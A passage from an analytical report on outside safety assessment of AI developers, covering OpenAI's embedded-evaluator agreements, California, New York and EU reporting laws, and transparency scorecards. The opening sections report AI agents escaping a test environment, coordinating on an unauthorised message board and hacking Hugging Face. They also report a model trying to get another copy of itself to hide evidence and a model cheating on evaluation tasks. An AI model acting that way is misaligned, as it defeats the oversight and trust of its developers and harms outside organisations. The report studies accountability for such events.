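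GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. OpenAI had also told METR about internal incidents, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found this partly reassuring, because a company that catches crude misbehaviour has a better chance of catching something worse. But it added that confirming this would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release does not provide.

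### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher on contract to METR worked at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

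OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. The investigators then questioned how OpenAI had compiled the data and pointed out that it was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them fuller records. In this case, private criticism led to better access, and METR thought the extra data greatly strengthened the report.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that activity leading up to the breach had begun in May. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation process or its planned fixes. They could explain in detail what the agents had done, but most questions about what OpenAI had done, which are more important for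 accountability, were out of scope.

METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. After feedback from OpenAI, METR also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR took no payment, but used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

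METR also admitted that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in after a serious incident, and that this concern had affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. It stood by its substantive conclusions, as it had with the pilot. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI rather than METR for the restrictive terms, and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents.

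OpenAI did make changes after the attack. According to Fortune, the company said it was examining its agents' chains of thought, tool use and actions much more closely. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the METR and Redwood assessment informed the company's own analysis. It is hard to say how much of the new monitoring resulted from that assessment, since OpenAI would presumably have tightened its monitoring anyway after its agents hacked another business. OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings and help identify improvements.

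OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, which showed that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone detecting it at the time. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about such failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. Their point fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's, because Hugging Face's security team had noticed that intrusion itself. Nobody outside Anthropic could have made it search its records or publish what it found.

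### The agreements of November 2026

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Ten days later the company published its principles for outside assessors, which included time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

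OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols for the programme. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Some delay is reasonable, since security researchers often wait for a company to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. But AI models change quickly, so after a long delay the findings could be about a model the company no longer uses.

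Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says they will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo's two planned reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

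METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed training run and level of access, and may study versions of the model from different stages of training. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

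In a six-week pilot from early December, Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, reviews OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms. OpenAI pays no fee but covers computing costs, and it must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can request more access, which OpenAI can refuse, and will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI receives the report before release and can request redactions of any non-public information, but Transluce may say whether the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

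Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. This is a serious restriction, because a model of this kind was the main driver of the Hugging Face attack. Transluce will, however, give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members have some power over the company but are part of OpenAI's own governance.

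Goodfire, by contrast, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but it is still odd for OpenAI to be assessed by a company it reportedly tried to buy.

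Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued in September that outsiders needed access equivalent to an employee's, because tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Transluce now says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Anthropic had given METR considerably broader access a month earlier.

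OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It and Transluce already plan to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but said it did not meet Altman's commitment, which seems right.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, about six weeks before it announced the agreements. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, had also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a programme manager.

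OpenAI said that the three researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quoted the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also denied abandoning its commitment to safety, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

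On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking information to the press and said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Korbak said separately that OpenAI had told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. They argued in the letter that the company was developing its policies for the investigation as the work went on, and that Korbak had tried to follow the policies in place at the time.

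Wang's case concerned an executive's email account. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, and that she had accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He said senior people at OpenAI knew about this work and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

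Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published the specific violations and the three have an obvious interest in their own version. Both accounts could also be partly true, for example if Korbak broke a rule in good faith while the rules were changing. The effect on OpenAI's remaining staff depends more on what they believe happened than on what did happen, and on whether they think they could lose their jobs for talking to an assessor.

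Assessors need those conversations because they can use records to answer only the questions they think to ask. METR needed OpenAI's staff to explain how they had compiled the data on the Hugging Face attack, and to collect more of it. Von Arx told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

Assessors can become much less likely to learn of a flaw when employees are reluctant to talk. Suppose ten employees know about a flaw, and each independently has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an assessor. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If fear reduces each person's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one mentions it falls to about 40%. If only three of the ten feel able to talk at all, each at that same 5%, it falls to about 14%.

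Apollo's terms limit its conversations with OpenAI employees. OpenAI has approved certain employees to talk to Apollo. If any other employee approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive discussion, although it can ask for access to more people. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. But asking for confirmation may reveal which employee provided the information.

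Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict outside assessors much more tightly. OpenAI did not end that work, and there is no evidence that the dismissals led to the restrictions in the November agreements. The three had also asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The list of approved employees clarifies this for the people on it but gives everyone else a reason to keep quiet.

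## Reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their outside assessors, and each could presumably end its arrangement. Under a reporting law, the legislature names the recipient, public money pays for it, and the company cannot withdraw because it dislikes a finding. A public authority is therefore more independent than METR in these respects, but it may see much less. The laws in California, New York and the European Union differ a good deal in how much they let the authority see.

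### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets danger thresholds and how it manages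 the risks of using its own models internally. The company must follow its framework. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

With each new model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how involved outside evaluators were. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but it must describe the redactions and keep the original text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether a redaction was honest. METR checked Anthropic's redactions at the time by reading the unredacted reports, but SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to do this.

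Under SB 53, assessments of internal use stay confidential. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company sends a summary of any such assessment to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. The law doesn't empower the office to demand the full assessment, question staff or inspect a model, so the office mostly sees what the company chose to summarise.

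The law expressly allows the office to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to other state agencies, but it has no such clause for summaries of internal use. Officials who read something alarming in a summary might first have to work out whether they could show it to the Attorney General, who alone can sue for the law's penalties. Those penalties depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million each.

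SB 53 does not require an outside audit. An earlier bill, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, would have made developers hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An earlier version of SB 53 also included annual audits, starting in 2030. That date was meant to give auditors time to grow as an industry, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* called a "nascent industry".

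Lawmakers dropped the audits to meet opponents' concerns. According to the later analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and moved assessments of internal use from public to confidential reporting. The final text requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but apparently allows it to use none.

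Lawmakers have since returned to the idea of auditing. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes an Illinois law of July 2026 that requires annual third-party audits of leading developers. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reports that in September Newsom signed two bills that set standards for outside audits and assessments of AI.

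Supporters of SB 53 see it as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and government bodies verify what the companies say about it. A year after the law passed, the report still calls for California to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem, so the verification half of the bargain is so far less developed. The field is also small. One contributor to the report now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the working group whose recommendations shaped SB 53 and now works at Anthropic.

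### New York's version and the federal threat

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) found that the amended act closely tracks California's SB 53, with additions on incidents, ownership disclosures, penalties and oversight. Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework, as in California.

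New York's recipient looks stronger, however. The amended law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience questioning reluctant companies. Developers will have 72 hours to disclose an incident, compared with 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

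Congress could override both state laws, and SB 53 provides that it would give way if Congress did. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would impose a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) noted that nobody had formally introduced it.

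A developer deciding how much to spend on compliance has to consider the chance that the duty will disappear. That possibility weakens the state laws somewhat even if Congress never acts.

### The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

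The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while other developers have to show this another way.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a signatory writes a framework and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework must define levels of risk in measurable terms and describe the safeguards for them. The company normally also has to send the Office a model report by the time it releases a model. The report includes the company's evaluation results and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The Office receives these documents essentially unredacted. The public may get summaries, but only where publishing them would help people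 assess or reduce the risk.

Signatories must also have independent external evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception is reasonable for now because there are so few qualified evaluators, but it would be a bad sign if companies still relied on it in a few years. The developer appoints the evaluators, so they are no more independent than METR or Apollo in how they are chosen.

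The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but the Act's duties still apply to Meta.

The Commission can do much more with a worrying report than California's Office of Emergency Services can. The Commission can demand documents, have independent experts evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information.

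### Which incidents count

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face about six months after SB 53 took effect, and the law did not require OpenAI to report the hack. California said the incident fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

This is because the definition of "critical safety incident" covers four kinds, and three require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth seems closer to what happened. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this. But the behaviour must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a company's lawyers could dispute at length what that phrase means.

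Mission Local pointed out that SB 53 also had not covered break-ins by systems at Anthropic and Meta, or a May incident in which agents tied to OpenAI hijacked a German website. Newsom's office replied that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". SB 53 provides for an annual review of the definitions that determine which models and developers it covers, but not of its definition of an incident.

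This gap is serious because near misses are how a regulator learns about a danger before it kills anyone, and in 2026 they were the main evidence available. New York's shorter deadline will help only with incidents that meet the state's definition.

European law has a similar difficulty. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that lawmakers wrote the Act's definition of a serious incident for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they later added rules for models. An incident counts as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The institute considered only the last of these plausible for the Hugging Face attack.

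The Code is clearer for its signatories. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, a description that seems to fit the Hugging Face attack fairly well.

### Employees who report problems

An employee may be the only source of information about an event that the definition of an incident doesn't cover. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give whoever uses it monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

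The protection is strong for the employees it covers. Once an employee shows in court that a report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while doing other work has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

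SB 53's new protections also do not cover employees who report to outside assessors, a gap that matters more after Korbak's dismissal. The protections could cover an employee who takes a concern to the Attorney General, but they do not cover one who takes the same concern to METR.

EU law protects more people, because the EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors as well as employees. The directive has applied to reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. The AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025.

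### Enforcement so far

The first public allegation that a company had violated SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive called the company's first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misaligned behaviour for any such model, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

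OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said this model lacked that autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the model's safety report. It also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and expert judgement.

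The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, said he did not find the framework ambiguous. As the Midas Project also argued, the time to fix any unclear wording was before the release. A company that interprets its own commitments after the fact, using its own tests, will usually conclude that it met them.

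The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. In Bovens's terms, the law had given the public a clear standard to cite and had led OpenAI to justify its conduct, but the forum with the power to pass judgement had not publicly done so.

California acted more forcefully after the Hugging Face attack. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, which his office described as part of a formal investigation (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued the company. The state accused OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations and endangering public and private computer systems (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

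The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because a breach of another statute can support an unfair-competition claim. But the state has built its biggest AI case around laws that long predate frontier AI frameworks. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were strictly controlled, then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. No court has tested these claims yet.

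The AI Office has had less time. During the first year of the Act's duties, the Commission promised to work with signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code, and it could not issue fines until 2 August 2026. No fines are publicly known so far, which is unsurprising after four months.

### What a fine is worth

The table applies the p × r × L rule to each law's maximum penalty. It assumes a 50% chance that the authority detects the problem and a 60% chance that a detected problem leads to the maximum penalty. The European figures are for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover.

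| Law | Maximum penalty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.3 million |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $0.3 million |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $0.9 million |
| EU AI Act | €600 million | €180 million |

A company that considered only money would spend up to $300,000 on a repair to avoid a 30% chance of a single $1 million penalty under SB 53. For a $20 million repair to be worthwhile at the same odds, the state would have to prove 67 separate violations. SB 53 does not say how to count violations, so a court might treat a long failure as many violations or as one. Even for the smallest company in the law's upper tier, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

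In Europe, a fine of about €67 million, only 11% of the maximum, would be enough to justify a €20 million repair, so the Commission could be quite lenient and still give a company reason to make the repair. The table probably also makes California's law look stronger than it is, because it assumes equal odds of detection even though the AI Office sees far more than the Office of Emergency Services.

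Other losses could make up for California's small fines. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but fines for these are also capped at $1 million, and the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's statement "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably be exempt. METR's criticism of the wording was more useful to readers than a prosecution would have been.

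Lawsuits under general law are a bigger threat. California's unfair-competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but the number of violations can be very large, and a court can also order a company to change its conduct. An order to rebuild its testing environment could cost OpenAI far more than a fine. The Iowa Attorney General leads a coalition of 15 states that says OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. But such lawsuits mostly follow a visible accident, so they add little to the expected cost of a deficiency that has not yet hurt anyone.

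Government agencies could act earlier by buying only from developers that passed an assessment. OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework includes such a "procurement gate". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the proposal presents a sequence of steps as a list of obligations and omits steps on which the gate and the audits depend. At present, however, a federal contract can weaken disclosure, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the contract's terms.

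Damage to a company's reputation is harder to estimate. The Midas Project's complaint brought OpenAI some bad press, but the model was already on sale. A confirmed violation, which no developer has faced so far, might worry large customers much more than the fine itself.

### Whether legal duties produce vaguer promises

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, so every precise promise creates some legal risk. Suppose a framework contains 40 commitments that an outsider could check, and the company has a 2% chance of missing each one in a given year, independently of the others. The company then has a 55% chance of missing at least one. If its lawyers turn 35 of them into statements of intent, that chance falls to about 10% without any improvement in safety.

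California's law does little to prevent this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a company could lawfully write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant, and could drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. The group preferred New York's bill because it required reasonable safety protocols, but later amendments brought that bill closer to California's law.

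The frameworks give mixed evidence. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate, binding compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Two months later it removed the policy's promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. This is roughly what the objection predicts, but Anthropic gave competition and the lack of government action as its reasons, not legal liability. The revised policy also increased disclosure by introducing regular risk reports, including the one METR criticised in May.

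In April 2025, months before SB 53 became law, OpenAI loosened its framework by reserving the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind, by contrast, expanded its framework that September to cover harmful manipulation. It is possible, as a defender of the objection could argue, that companies were already preparing for the European rules. The same few laws apply to nearly all the leading developers, so there is no good comparison group.

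I doubt that SB 53's penalties explain much of the vagueness in companies' frameworks. If the fines are too small to justify a serious repair, they are also too small to justify much rewriting. Companies also already risked being sued over misleading assurances, as California's case against OpenAI shows. Vague wording has a drawback for companies too, because customers and journalists can read it. The objection would matter more if California raised its penalties without setting minimum requirements for a framework's content.

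The European Code partly avoids the problem by requiring signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. A signatory can still choose a weak threshold, but the AI Office can ask why. California could require something similar, starting with one measurable threshold and its corresponding safeguard in every framework.

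## Public scorecards of AI developers

Anyone can grade a safety framework or model report once a developer publishes it, and several groups of researchers and campaigners do. Developers do not choose these graders and cannot stop them from publishing, so in those respects the graders are more independent than METR. But they see only what companies publish or volunteer because, unlike restaurant inspectors, they cannot inspect the companies on site.

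### How the scorecards work

Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton created the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has scored developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators since 2023. The indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest round, in which the researchers asked 23 companies for a report on their flagship model. Seven sent one, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, and every company could contest its score.

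The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Ten companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, did not take part and received no score. The researchers named them, whereas a company could leave METR's pilot without the public knowing.

The Transparency Index gives companies points for disclosure. A company that publishes alarming test results earns the same point as one that publishes reassuring results, so candour does not lower a company's score, but the scores cannot show which company is safer. Only about a quarter of the indicators concern risks, safeguards, monitoring after release and internal accountability. Others cover topics such as water use and the cost of training.

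The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge safety itself. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathers evidence on 37 indicators from public sources and a company survey. Seven outside experts then grade the companies from A to F in six domains, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. Not every expert grades every domain.

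In the July 2026 Index, Anthropic ranked first of nine companies with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for "existential safety", which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems. Five companies answered the survey. xAI had answered it for every earlier edition but did not this time.

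Some of the indicators measure agreement with a policy position more than risk management. One is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Another indicator gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey. The panel includes the founder of Encode, which sponsored SB 53. The graders may therefore not be neutral, even though none of this makes them dependent on developers.

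SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades only the companies' safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues applied SaferAI's 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The criteria draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores range from 0%, when a framework does not mention a practice, to 100%, for exemplary implementation, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

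A criterion's share of the total rating is its own weight multiplied by the weights of the categories above it. In the July 2025 version, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) reproduced, identifying risks made up 25% of the total. Classifying known risks made up 40% of the score for identifying risks, and covering the risks in the research literature made up half of the score for classifying them. Covering the literature was therefore worth 5% of the total, and Anthropic's score of 50% on it added 2.5 percentage points to its rating.

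Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks, with results ranging from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere and a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would score 51%. At least half of what SaferAI wants therefore already exists somewhere in the industry, which is evidence against the complaint that its criteria are impossible to meet.

The AI Safety Index grades frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and evidence, although its own panel does the scoring. When both rate a framework as weak, their agreement is therefore less independent than it looks.

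### Three editions of the Transparency Index

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Much of both the rise and the fall came from changes in how the researchers measured.

For its 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Stanford CRFM searched for public information about companies itself. In 2024 it kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024) reports that companies published new information on about 16 indicators each. But the 2024 edition scored only companies that had agreed to take part, which probably raised the average score.

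In 2025 the researchers also scored companies that had sent nothing. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. For the nine companies in both editions, the published changes imply an average fall of five or six points, compared with 17 for the headline figure. So about two-thirds of the apparent fall came from the change in the companies the Index covered.

The remaining fall is hard to interpret because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers made several of the others stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation". Anthropic and Mistral had also stopped preparing their own reports, and reports that the researchers compile can include only published information.

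Comparing a company's answers on the same subject from year to year gives better evidence of a real decline. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta still disclosed the type of chip it had used, but no longer said how many. These are only examples, but they do not depend on how anyone scored the companies.

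Six companies appear in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | +41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | +27 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | −13 |
| Meta | 54 | 31 | −23 |

The six companies' average score rose from 36 to 43, but AI21 Labs and Amazon account for all the increase. The average of the other four fell from about 45 to 38. The companies with the lowest initial scores gained the most, while those with the highest lost the most. This pattern fits quite well with Wan and colleagues' suggestion that major companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to be highly transparent.

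Companies have also become less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30% in 2025.

### Promises to the White House

Graders can also score companies against their own promises. Sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

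The companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. They did worst on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company might reasonably keep quiet about its defences against theft, and some signatories largely do not develop models. The study also could not show whether the commitments changed what companies did, since a company got full credit for a practice it would have followed anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to clarify what changed.

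### What companies did after criticism

The best-known response to a published deficiency concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in early 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's capabilities and risks. On 9 April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that this appeared to violate promises Google had made to the American government and at international summits. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* argued that without the model card, outsiders could not tell whether the company was behaving sensibly.

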